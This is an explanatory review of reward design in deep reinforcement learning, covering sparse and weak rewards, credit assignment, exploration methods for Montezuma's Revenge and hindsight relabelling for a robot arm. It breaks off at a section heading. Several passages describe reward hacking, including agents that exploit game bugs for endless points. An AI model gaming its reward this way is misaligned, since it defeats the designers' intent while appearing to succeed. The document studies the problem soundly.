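# Reward design in deep reinforcement learning: sparse rewards, weak reward signals and the scarcity of open training environments

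## How reward drives learning, and three ways it fails

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being shown the right moves. Each attempt receives a numerical score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the moves. Researchers have used this method to train Go-playing programs, simulated robots and, more recently, language models that solve mathematics problems and repair software. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward as a proxy for what the designer wants. An agent that collects as much reward as possible should therefore do the intended task, but often it does not.

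### A corridor of five squares

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses an example small enough to work by hand. The learner, or agent, moves up or down a column of five squares, one square at each step. Suppose it starts in the middle. The attempt ends when the agent reaches the top or bottom square. Moving to the bottom square gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0.

The environment is the world the agent acts in. It determines what the agent can observe and do, and what its actions change. An episode (or rollout) is one complete attempt. The reward function assigns a number to what the agent does. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action. In this example, it needs only three numbers, the probability of moving down from each of the three inner squares. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network, sometimes with billions of parameters, computes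 the action probabilities.

Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. By this rule, a robot's motors are part of the environment. The reward computation is also part of the environment, even when the agent knows exactly how it works, because the reward defines the task.

The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. For a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1,

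$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, moving straight down twice from the middle earns 0 and then 1, for a return of 0.9. An agent that first moves up a square reaches the bottom on its fourth move and gets $0.9^3 = 0.729$, so the shorter route has the higher return. Both routes would have the same return if $\gamma$ were 1. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts, so neither direction has any value from the middle square. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto also gives a more technical reason for discounting: it is the mathematically simplest way to handle tasks that may never end.

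At the start, the agent doesn't know which end of the corridor has the reward. To find out, it has to explore, which means trying actions whose value is still unknown instead of actions that already look good. The simplest method is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with some small probability. This is enough in the corridor, since even purely random moves from the middle end at the rewarded square half the time.

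### Making good actions likelier

How does a return change a policy? The most direct answer is the policy gradient. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of its Spinning Up tutorial, derives it from the rule for differentiating a logarithm. With a constant baseline, the estimate from a batch of $N$ episodes is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,(R_i - b)$$

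Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the policy $\pi$, and $R_i$ for the return of episode $i$. The gradient term is the direction in which to shift the parameters to make action $a_t$ more likely in situation $s_t$. The baseline $b$ is roughly the expected return. The training program takes a small step along $\hat g$, which makes each action more likely in proportion to how far the return exceeded the baseline, or less likely if the return fell short. It then collects new episodes and repeats.

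Suppose the corridor agent starts out equally likely to move up or down from every square and plays two episodes, one straight down (return 0.9) and one straight up (return 0). With the average return, 0.45, as the baseline, the two downward moves each get a weight of +0.45 and the two upward moves −0.45. If the policy stores one number per square and converts it to a probability with a logistic function, a step of size 1 raises the chance of moving down in the middle square from 50% to about 56%, without anyone having labelled down as the correct move.

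If every episode in the batch earns zero, the average is also zero, so every bracket $(R_i - b)$ and the whole sum are zero, whatever the agent did. An attempt that came within one square of success counts exactly as much as one that failed immediately, and the agent learns nothing from the batch. If the baseline is a poor estimate, say 0.1, each action gets a small push downwards, but a lemma in the same OpenAI chapter shows that these pushes cancel on average, so they only add noise.

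This happens constantly in the training of language models, where a common method draws a group of answers to one question and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves that in this setting a group with equal rewards contributes no reward-weighted gradient, and that if each answer succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers fails entirely with probability $(1-p)^G$. At a 1% success rate, 92% of groups of eight fail entirely. A group in which every answer succeeds also contributes no such gradient, though this is less worrying. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) describes a group of four failed answers that all receive zero reward, although some are partly correct. In that paper's experiments, 83% of attempts on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, earned no reward.

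### Sparse, weak and wrong

A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere and appears only on rare events, such as finishing the task. On a course of 20 forks with two paths each, an agent might be rewarded only at the finish, which it reaches by choosing correctly at every fork. Random play succeeds with probability $1/2^{20}$, or once in 1,048,576 attempts on average. An agent would need about 727,000 attempts for an even chance of seeing one reward, and until it does, its updates have no reward to draw on. With 30 forks, the probability of success falls below one in a billion.

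Almost all of the difficulty is in getting the first success. If a few lucky attempts raise the chance of the right turn at each fork from 50% to just 55%, success becomes nearly seven times as frequent, about one attempt in 156,000. At 90% per fork, it is one in eight. Sparsity therefore depends on both the reward and the policy, and the same reward can be too sparse for one agent to learn from but adequate for another. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) observes that applying reinforcement learning to an early, weaker checkpoint of a language model worsens the sparsity, because too few of its answers are correct. The problem is worst when answers are marked strictly right or wrong. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) notes that a model that gives the target answer a probability near zero may never produce it, and so never receive a learning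 signal.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) gives an example of this from a run that trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from public software projects. After much work to stop it from collapsing, the training was stable, but the average reward did not improve. It was about 0.20 at step 16 and 0.18 at step 146. Only about 5% of attempts passed any test, so the model had too few successes to learn from.

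A weak reward signal is a separate problem, in which the agent does receive reward, but the reward differs too little, or too noisily, between better and worse behaviour to guide learning. If one habit leads to success 52% of the time and another 50%, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 or 0, it takes roughly 5,000 attempts of each before the gap is twice its standard error. For a gap of 20 percentage points, about 50 attempts of each are enough. The agent collects plenty of reward in both cases, but the reward carries little information when the gap is small.

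Rewards can be noisy even when the checker marks every answer accurately, because the marks can be a poor guide to which reasoning deserves encouragement. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) took answers from two 30-billion-parameter language models and sampled fresh continuations of their reasoning. When the original answer to a hard problem was short and correct, the continuations were right on average as little as 74% of the time, which suggests that some of the original answers were lucky guesses. The paper also found that many wrong answers contained reasoning that was heading toward a correct solution.

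A reward can also fail by encouraging the wrong behavior. Designers often use a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what they want, and it can depart from their intention. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a chess program that is rewarded for taking pieces and might find a way to take them at the cost of losing the game. Earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task is called reward hacking. The problem is the proxy itself rather than exploration or noise. The reward may be frequent and clear, but the policy gradient still trains the agent toward the wrong behavior.

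Distinguishing these failures matters because a cure for one can be useless or harmful for another. More attempts average out the noise in a weak signal, but they barely help in the sparse task with 20 forks, and they give an agent with a wrong reward more practice at exploiting it. Extra reward for partial progress (reward shaping) can rescue a sparse task, but if chosen carelessly it can easily make the reward wrong. One form, potential-based shaping, avoids that risk. The training record is only partly useful for diagnosis. Under a sparse reward the return stays at zero, and under a weak one it fluctuates without much of a trend. Under a wrong reward the return climbs as it would in successful training, so someone has to watch the agent's behaviour to notice the problem.

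### Which action earned the reward

Even an agent that has reached the goal must work out which earlier actions led to the reward, a problem called credit assignment. The problem goes back to Marvin Minsky in 1961. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) illustrate it with an environment in which the first action alone decides the outcome, but the reward comes only at the end.

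In such an environment, if an episode of ten actions succeeds, the simple policy gradient gives all ten the same upward push, even though nine of them had nothing to do with the success. Over many episodes, the pushes on those nine cancel out because the actions appear in successes and failures alike, while the push on the decisive action keeps its direction. The method therefore learns eventually, but it needs more attempts as episodes get longer. *What Broke & Why* lists this as a second problem for its coding run, where one final reward had to cover about ten rounds of commands.

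To simplify credit assignment, an agent can ignore rewards that came before an action, which is always safe because the action cannot have caused them. It can also give most of the credit to the latest actions. Pignatelli and colleagues point out that most methods do this, and that it fails when the decisive action came much earlier, because the agent then reinforces whatever it happened to be doing just before the reward arrived. Discounting has a similar bias. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps ahead is worth less than 0.00003 now.

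A delayed reward is not necessarily sparse, although the two often occur together and, according to Pignatelli and colleagues, the literature often confuses them. In the first-action example, half of all random episodes succeed, so reward is frequent but late. The key-to-door task, a standard test, can combine both difficulties. The agent must pick up a key and later use it to open a door with the reward behind it. Exploration has to produce the whole sequence at least once. Credit assignment then has to connect the reward to picking up the key, which has no value under a policy that never goes on to the door.

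### What an environment contains

A training environment consists of one or more starting situations, the observations and actions available to the agent, a rule for what each action changes, a condition that ends the episode, and a reward function. For a language model that repairs software, the environment usually consists of a set of tasks (each a bug report and the code it concerns), an isolated computer where the model's commands run, and a grader, which is a program or model that scores the attempt, for instance by running tests. Yu and colleagues note that the environment fixes the situations, the actions and their effects, but the task designer has to design the reward.

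In other kinds of machine learning, a researcher can publish a data set for others to train on. In reinforcement learning, the agent generates the data by acting, and a different policy generates different data. A log of the original run records what one policy did, but not what would have happened if it had acted differently. Another laboratory therefore needs the environment itself to repeat the training.

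Small details of the environment matter, too. If the corridor agent starts one square nearer the bottom, random play wins three times in four instead of half the time, even though the method is no better. Results also vary so much between runs of identical code that Murphy warns it is hard to draw valid conclusions. A single reported score is therefore weak evidence, and somebody has to run the experiment again. Without the grader, an outsider can hardly tell a skilled policy from one that found a loophole. An open environment makes these checks possible because anyone may download, run and change its code, tasks and grader.

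Ten cases illustrate these problems. *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game, shows exploration under an extremely sparse reward, and a robot arm shows how an agent can learn from failed attempts. A simulated bicycle that rode in circles shows when extra reward is safe. A racing boat that never finished shows how pursuing a score can fail to achieve the score's purpose. Three cases compare sources of reward: reward functions written by experts and language models, reward models that learn to predict human judgement, and, in DeepSeek-R1, a verifiable reward based on checking the final answer. OpenAI Gym shows how shared environments affect reproducibility, Anthropic's private coding environments show how outsiders try to repeat a finding without access to the original environments, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 tasks show what an open release contains.

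## Montezuma's Revenge: a game that almost never gives a reward

*Montezuma's Revenge* is a 1984 platform game for the Atari 2600. The player guides an explorer through the rooms of an underground pyramid, collecting keys and gems and avoiding traps. The game is part of the Arcade Learning Environment, a shared collection of games that laboratories use to compare their agents, and it became the standard example of sparse rewards.

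### The first room

The explorer starts on a platform near the top of the room, with a locked door on each side and a key out of reach on the left. To get the key, the explorer climbs down a ladder, jumps to a hanging rope, jumps from the rope to a ledge on the right, climbs down a second ladder, runs left along the floor, jumps over a rolling skull, climbs a third ladder and jumps to the key. The player loses a life if the explorer falls too far or touches the skull. The key gives 100 points, the first in the game. Going back up and opening a door gives another 300.

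The player earns no points before getting the key. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) estimates that uniformly random play produces a reward about once every half a million steps.

DQN, which DeepMind published in 2015, was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to reach human level in a large number of Atari games, but it scored about zero in this one. Its neural network estimates, for each action, the discounted return that will follow. Training moves the estimate $Q(s,a)$ for action $a$ in situation $s$ toward

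$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next situation $s'$. While every reward is zero, estimates of zero fit the data perfectly and give no reason to prefer one action to another. To explore, DQN replaces some of its actions with random ones. This works in Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, because random moves soon hit the ball and a brick breaks. In the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, random moves mostly end in a fall.

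Poor exploration may be only part of the explanation. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) points out that even a random agent finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps, and that large agents without any special exploration method reliably reach about 2,500 points. DQN trained for 50 million steps, in which random play would collect roughly a hundred rewards. But DQN kept only the latest million steps in memory and sampled training examples uniformly from them, so it used each rewarded step about eight times on average before discarding it. Each use passed the value of the key back by only one of the many steps leading to it.

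### Counting what the agent has seen

One solution is to give the agent a bonus for reaching situations it has rarely seen. This bonus is called an intrinsic reward because it depends on the agent's own experience and not on the task. In a small environment, a program can count the visits $N(s)$ to each situation $s$ and add a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$, which shrinks at the same rate as the statistical uncertainty about that situation. This fails with Atari screens because the exact same picture seldom appears twice, so nearly every count is zero.

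Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate that similar screens share. They used a density model, a program that assigns a probability to each screen on the basis of the screens so far. Let $\rho$ be the probability of screen $x$ before the model trains on it, and $\rho'$ the probability just afterwards. If the model were keeping real counts, one more sighting would raise the count $\hat N$ and the total $\hat n$ by one each:

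$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}$$

Solving the two equations gives the pseudo-count

$$\hat N(x) = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

If one sighting raises the probability from 1% to 1.98%, the pseudo-count is 1. If it raises it only from 1% to 1.01%, the pseudo-count is about 99, because a model that hardly changes must already have seen many similar screens. The agent then receives a bonus of

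$$0.05\,\bigl(\hat N(x) + 0.01\bigr)^{-1/2}$$

on top of the game's reward. This comes to 0.5 for a completely new screen, 0.05 at a pseudo-count of 1 and 0.005 at 100.

Bellemare and colleagues added the bonus to an improved version of DQN. Within 50 million game frames, less than ten days of play at the console's 60 frames per second, the agent consistently passed through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms. One run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames. The agent had no knowledge of the game beyond the screen and the score. Several groups later refined the method. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), for example, replaced the simple density model with neural networks. According to Burda and colleagues, none of the later work exceeded the original result before their own.

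### A bonus from a random network

Random network distillation (RND), the method of Burda and colleagues, needs no density model. It uses two neural networks. The target network $f$ has random weights that never change, so it turns each screen into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. The predictor $\hat f$ trains on the screens the agent meets and learns to reproduce the target's output. The bonus is the predictor's error:

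$$i(x) = \lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

The predictor's error is small on screens like those it was trained on and large on unfamiliar ones. The target's output doesn't have to mean anything, because the method uses only the error.

The agent learns from the sum of this bonus and the game's reward, with a separate estimate of future return for each. This allows the bonus estimate to include bonuses from later games. If it stopped at "game over", a risky jump toward an unknown room could lose the agent all future bonuses, and it would learn to be too cautious. The estimate for the game's reward must stop there, because otherwise the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

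After about 2 billion frames, a little over a year of continuous play, the agent averaged 8,152 points. The average human score usually used for comparison is 4,753. Without the bonus, the same learning method (PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy) averaged 2,497. In another experiment, one run visited all 24 rooms and scored 17,500, again with no information about the game beyond the screen and the score. When Burda and colleagues removed the game's points from training, the agent still found more than half the rooms, because keys and doors lead to new screens.

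The agent seldom finished the first level, though. The level has six doors and four keys, and each key opens one door and then disappears. The last two doors are together near the exit, so the player has to save two keys for them instead of using those keys on easier doors for immediate points. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) calculates that finishing the level requires collecting at least three keys and visiting at least 15 rooms. The novelty bonus helps with local choices, such as whether to touch an unfamiliar object, but Burda and colleagues found that it gave too little incentive to save keys for doors many rooms away.

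### The noisy television

An older kind of bonus rewards the agent for errors in predicting the next screen from the current screen and action. Its well-known flaw is that the agent can get stuck watching something random from which it learns nothing. If a room in the environment contains a television showing static, the agent will stay in front of it, because the static is unpredictable and the prediction error never falls.

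This happened in *Montezuma's Revenge* even though the game has no television. Burda and colleagues trained with sticky actions, a setting in which the game has a chance, usually 25%, of ignoring the agent's latest command and repeating the previous one. Researchers use it to stop agents from memorising one fixed sequence of moves. An agent with the older bonus kept moving back and forth across the boundary between two rooms. A repeated command there could carry it into the next room or leave it where it was, so the next screen stayed unpredictable. The agent averaged 400 points, which is the reward for collecting one key and opening one door.

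RND avoids this trap because its predictor only has to match the target network's output for the current screen, and that output is fixed. Both rooms soon become familiar and the bonus fades. But this only partly solves the problem. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, warn that RND can still assign high novelty to random observations indefinitely. A screen of actual static, for example, keeps showing patterns the predictor has never trained on.

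Another remedy, from 1991, rewards the agent for learning progress, the amount by which its prediction error falls after a new observation. An agent watching static makes no progress, so it gets no reward. Measuring progress used to take too much computation for large experiments. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) tests a recent version that began to score in *Montezuma's Revenge* within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million in the same comparison.

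### Going back before exploring

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, argued that novelty bonuses fail for two further reasons, which they call detachment and derailment. Detachment occurs because a bonus runs out. An agent may explore half of one maze, wander by chance into a second and finish that. By then it has used up the bonus on the path to the unexplored half of the first maze, and its network may have forgotten the way. Derailment occurs because agents explore by constantly adding random actions, even on the way to a distant place that only a precise sequence of moves can reach. If one move in 20 is random and the route takes 100 precise moves, fewer than 1% of attempts arrive without a random move.

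Their algorithm, Go-Explore, has no bonus. It keeps an archive of places and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a place from the archive, with a preference for those it has seldom visited or that recently led somewhere new.
2. Return there directly, by loading a saved state of the game.
3. Take random actions for 100 steps, repeating the previous action 95% of the time.
4. Add any new place to the archive, with its saved state and the actions that led there. If the place is already in the archive, keep whichever route has the higher score, or the shorter one if the scores are equal.

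A "place" here is a cell, a group of similar screens. The program forms cells without knowledge of the game by shrinking each screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels with a few levels of brightness. Screens that produce the same image share a cell.

This first phase uses no neural network. After 1.2 billion frames, 57 of 100 runs had solved the first level. But each run produces only a recording of button presses, which fails as soon as the timing changes. A second phase uses successful recordings to train a policy. It starts the agent near the end of a recording, where a reward is only a few steps away, and trains it with PPO until it scores at least as well as the recording. It then moves the starting point back a little and repeats the process until the agent starts from the beginning of the game.

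The finished policies averaged 43,763 points, compared with 34,900 for human experts. The second phase took another 4.35 billion frames. Each policy learned from ten recordings, each from a separate exploration, so producing one policy took about 16 billion frames of play in total.

A second version used information about the game that hand-written code read from the screen. Its cells recorded the explorer's position, the room, the level, and the rooms where the explorer had found the keys it was holding. This version averaged 666,474 points. A revised Go-Explore, described in *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020; published in *Nature* in 2021), raised the figure to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. Without the extra information, the revised version scored 43,791, almost the same as the original Go-Explore without it. Most of the difference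 between tens of thousands of points and more than a million therefore came from telling the program what counts as a different place.

### The argument over resets

The blog post that first announced Go-Explore started a dispute about whether the method was solving the same problem as competing methods. Go-Explore could load saved states at any time, and the game was deterministic during its exploration phase, whereas RND had to play from the start and handle sticky actions throughout training. The only randomness in the blog post's tests was a random wait of up to 30 frames at the start of each game.

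Ecoffet and colleagues answered in the 2019 paper by adding sticky actions to the second phase and to all final tests, which produced the scores above. They also narrowed their claim, arguing that some tasks require a policy to handle randomness only once it is in use. Engineers already train most robots in simulators, which can save and restore states and repeat events. Ecoffet and colleagues saw no reason to forbid resets during training for such tasks. They agreed that the published method did not apply to learning directly in the physical world.

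The sticky-action tests rule out a memorised sequence, because a fixed list of button presses fails when the game randomly repeats commands. The comparison with RND is still unequal, because restoring a saved state removes the need to get back to a distant room, which is the difficulty that defeats most agents. Ecoffet and colleagues also describe a case in which predictable training could mislead. If crossing a busy highway always works at one exact moment in the simulator, the program will record that crossing and ignore the slower, safe bridge, and no amount of later training will make the crossing reliable.

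The *Nature* paper also tested a version that never loads a saved state. Instead, it trains a policy that receives a destination as part of its input (as does the robot arm that learns from relabelled goals) and walks back to the chosen cell under sticky actions. This version averaged 97,728 points, so returning first works without resets. But it used the hand-coded information about rooms and keys, and the paper gives no score for it without that information.

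### Agent57: one agent for every game

All these methods concentrated on a few hard games. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, set out to beat the average human score in all 57 games of the Atari benchmark with one set of settings. Their agent's intrinsic reward multiplies two kinds of novelty:

$$r^{\text{int}}_t = r^{\text{episodic}}_t \cdot \min\{\max\{\alpha_t, 1\}, 5\}$$

The episodic part compares the current screen with a memory of the current episode, which is cleared when a new episode starts. The factor $\alpha_t$ is lifelong novelty, which the agent measures with RND. It can multiply the episodic reward by up to 5 but never reduces it. The agent therefore still earns a bonus for travelling through many rooms in one episode, even after thousands of games, whereas a bonus from RND alone fades permanently.

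Novelty-seeking helps more in some games than in others. Agent57 trains 32 policies, each with its own weight on the intrinsic reward, from 0 to 0.3, and its own discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.9999. At the start of every episode, a separate procedure chooses which policy to play. It favours those with high game scores in recent episodes and tries the others often enough to detect changes in their scores.

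Agent57 beat the human average in all 57 games and averaged 9,352 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*. An intermediate version without the procedure for choosing policies scored 11,540, so that procedure made the agent more general but did not help in this game. Agent57 received no game-specific information and used no saved states, but it needed 90 billion frames per game, more than 47 years of play at normal speed, according to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022). It also trained and played with sticky actions switched off. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet and colleagues objected that these conditions were easier than the field's standard, much the same complaint that others had made about Go-Explore.

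### Where matters stand in 2026

The highest recent score without hand-coded cells comes from Mhammedi and Cohan at Google Research. Their method, Go-With-Uncertainty (GowU), runs many copies of the game at once with random actions. When a copy loses a life, the program moves it to the state of the surviving copy with the highest score. Rewards are rare, so scores often tie, and the program then chooses the copy on the least familiar screen, as measured by RND's prediction error. The method uses novelty to direct the search, so it doesn't have to train a policy on a bonus that keeps changing. When Mhammedi and Cohan removed the novelty measure, exploration failed. As in Go-Explore, a second phase then trains a policy backwards from the best recordings.

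The resulting policies averaged 196,312 points, and the worst of ten training runs reached 130,501. Sticky actions were on throughout, which answers half of the objection to Go-Explore, but the method still relies on saved states.

| Method | Average score | Play, in game frames | Loads saved states | Game knowledge supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-counts, Bellemare and colleagues | 6,600 (one run) | 100 million | No | None |
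| RND, Burda and colleagues | 8,152 | 2 billion | No | None |
| Go-Explore, Ecoffet and colleagues | 43,763 | 1.2 billion per exploration, then 4.35 billion | Yes | None in the cells |
| Go-Explore with game information, Ecoffet and colleagues | 666,474 | About 0.6 billion per exploration, then 4.59 billion | Yes | Position, room, level, keys |
| Agent57, Badia and colleagues | 9,352 | 90 billion | No | None |
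| GowU, Mhammedi and Cohan | 196,312 | 0.4 billion per exploration, then a larger training phase | Yes | One bug to avoid |

Agents passed human scores long ago, but progress has been much slower for agents that must play from the beginning each time and receive only the screen image as input. The best such agent in Mhammedi and Cohan's comparison, a novelty-seeking method called BYOL-Hindsight, scores about 14,500 points. Researchers still use the game to test new ideas, but they often give the agent extra help. *TopoExplore* (2026), for example, reads the level, room, keys and position from the game's memory.

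Large amounts of play have been enough on some other hard games. In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) used PPO to train a policy from scratch on Craftax, a game of survival and dungeon exploration. After 20 billion steps, the policy earned 71% of the maximum return. Craftax rewards many small achievements, so its first reward is much easier to find than the key in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

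Agents built on language models approach such games differently. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, a difficult dungeon game in which death is permanent. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that it succeeded on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns, using software it had written to play the game. A month later, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) described four agents that started with nothing in a new world, wrote 2,783 programs, died 605 times and killed the final dragon after 27 hours.

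Both wins required thousands of dependent steps, far more than the route to the first key. But neither agent had to discover by random action that a key opens a door. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about popular games, and Kenny's agent could also consult NetHack's source code. By the standard that people applied to Go-Explore, this is a lot of prior knowledge. The results show that such knowledge can replace blind exploration where it exists, but they provide little evidence about how an agent would find the first reward in a task that nobody has written about.

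### Finding a reward that is wrong

Better exploration doesn't correct a faulty reward, and can make the fault easier to find. After each level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player enters a treasure room full of gems worth 1,000 points each, and the game soon moves on to the next level. Go-Explore found a sequence of actions that keeps the game from moving on, so that gems keep appearing indefinitely. Of the 57 explorations that solved the first level without game information, 51 had this bug in their highest-scoring recording. Ecoffet and colleagues filtered out these recordings before training a policy, so that the bug would not inflate the scores. Seven years later, GowU found another bug, which Mhammedi and Cohan blocked by treating the situation as a death.

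A novelty bonus can also distort a correct reward. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because such dangerous moments were rare in its experience. Badia and colleagues demonstrated the conflict between bonus and reward in a room of 15 by 15 squares, empty except for one coin. Touching the coin earns 1 point and ends the episode. If the bonus for new squares is large enough, an agent gets the highest total by visiting every square except the one with the coin.

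## A robot arm that learns from failed attempts

A novelty bonus sends an agent toward unfamiliar situations, even ones unrelated to the task. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) instead dealt with sparse rewards by having the agent learn from failed attempts. Their example is a hockey player who shoots at the net and misses to the right. A standard learning method gets almost nothing from this attempt. But the shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so it shows how to hit that spot.

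### Three tasks and one kind of reward

The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, simulated a robot arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. They gave it three tasks:

- **Pushing:** move a box to a target on the table, with the fingers locked.
- **Sliding:** hit a puck so that it stops at a target beyond the arm's reach.
- **Pick-and-place:** grasp a box and lift it to a target in the air.

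The target changes every episode. The arm receives a reward of −1 for every step that leaves the object too far from the target, and 0 otherwise. An arm that never gets the object there receives −1 every time, which is as uninformative as a constant zero.

In goal-conditioned learning, the policy receives the target as part of its input, so one network can learn to reach many targets. The arm was trained this way with DDPG, which adapts DQN's approach to continuous movements, using one network to choose the action and a second to estimate the return that will follow. DDPG alone solved none of the three tasks. With a count-based novelty bonus, it made some progress on sliding but none on the other two.

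### Pretending that the miss was the goal

Hindsight experience replay (HER) adds relabelling to this training:

1. Choose a target $g$, run an episode, and store every step with its state, action, reward, next state and target.
2. Look up where the object was at the end, and call that place $g'$.
3. Store a second copy of every step with $g'$ in place of $g$, and recompute the rewards. The final step now earns 0, because the object is at $g'$.
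4. Train the networks on random samples from both copies.

The second copy is valid training data because the target affects what the arm does but not how the box responds. The learning method must be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions that a different policy chose. DQN and DDPG can do this, while PPO in its usual form needs fresh data from the current policy.

Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a puzzle. The state is a row of $n$ bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent must turn a random starting row into a random target row in at most $n$ flips. Suppose the start is 0000 and the target is 1011, and the agent flips bits 2, 4, 1 and 2 again. The row becomes 0100, 0101, 1101 and 1001. All four flips earn −1. If the target had been 1001, the last flip would have earned 0, so the network learns from the relabelled copy that flipping bit 2 is right when the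 row is 1101 and the target is 1001. From many such examples, the network can learn the general rule of flipping a bit that differs from the target.

DQN solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits, or 8,192 possible rows, until relabelling was added, when it solved the 50-bit version, which has about $10^{15}$ rows. A novelty bonus would not help much at that size, because the agent already sees new rows all the time and there are too many to search.

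On the arm, DDPG with HER solved all three tasks almost perfectly. The choice of substitute target mattered most for sliding. The best method gave each step four or eight substitutes, drawn from places the object reached later in the same episode. Relabelling helped even when the real target never changed, though the arm learned faster when it practised with many targets. The researchers then moved a pick-and-place policy from the simulator to a physical robot, where it succeeded in two of five trials. The policy had trained on exact box positions, so small errors in the camera's estimates made it fail. After they retrained it with random errors of about a centimetre, it succeeded in all five trials.

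### When a denser reward made learning worse

An obvious alternative is to reward the arm according to the distance between object and target, so that every movement of the object changes the score. Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced the sparse reward with several versions of

$$r = \lambda\,|g - x|^p - |g - x'|^p$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the object's positions before and after the action, and $\lambda$ and $p$ are settings. With $\lambda = 0$, the arm pays a penalty for the remaining distance. With $\lambda = 1$, it earns a reward for reducing the distance. None of these rewards solved any task, with or without HER. Rescaling the distances, clipping large ones and adding a reward for moving the gripper toward the object did not help either.

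The paper offers two explanations. The first is that the distance reward measures something different from success. Suppose a pushing attempt succeeds if the box finishes within 7 cm of the target. One policy always leaves the box 10 cm away, and another leaves it exactly on target half the time and 20 cm away the other half. The average squared distance is 100 cm² for the first policy and 200 cm² for the second, so the distance reward is higher for the first policy even though it never succeeds.

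The second explanation is that a distance penalty discourages exploration. Suppose the penalty is the squared distance in centimetres and a box starts 15 cm from the target. Leaving it alone gives a penalty of 225. A clumsy push that is equally likely to move it 5 cm closer or 5 cm further away gives a penalty of 100 or 400, an average of 250. An arm that can't yet push accurately does better by not touching the box, and Andrychowicz and colleagues saw this behaviour in some of their runs.

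A follow-up from OpenAI, *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018), weakens the result somewhat. It introduced open versions of the arm tasks and added a simulated hand that turns blocks, eggs and pens. On these tasks, HER learned from dense rewards but learned better from sparse ones, while plain DDPG usually did better with dense rewards. The complete failure with dense rewards in 2017 therefore probably depended on details of the set-up, but HER learned better from sparse rewards in both studies. A likely reason is that relabelling already makes the sparse reward frequent, which removes the main benefit of a dense reward and leaves its distortions.

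Plappert and colleagues suggest two more disadvantages of dense rewards. The value network has to learn a complicated function of distances and rotations, when it could simply learn to separate success from failure. A dense reward also pushes the policy toward the most direct route, even if it would be better to get a proper grip on the object first.

These experiments tested simple distance formulas that replaced the success reward. Adding extra reward to the success reward could still work under the right conditions, as the case of the simulated bicycle shows.

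### What relabelling requires

HER works only if a program can determine which goal any given state achieves. This is easy for the arm, because the goal is a position and the simulator tracks the object's position. The program must also be able to compute the reward for any combination of state, action and goal. Plappert and colleagues therefore built their environments to report the achieved goal alongside the desired one, and to let the training program call the reward function with a substitute goal. An environment that returns only a score doesn't allow this. If a person had to judge each result, every substitute goal would need a new judgement.

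The method also needs some failed attempts that move the box. If the arm never touches the box, the substitute target is where the box already was, so every relabelled step earns 0 and the arm learns nothing about moving it. This was a problem in the pick-and-place task, where random movements almost never produce a grasp. Andrychowicz and colleagues at first started half the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found this unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table.

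### Mistaking luck for skill

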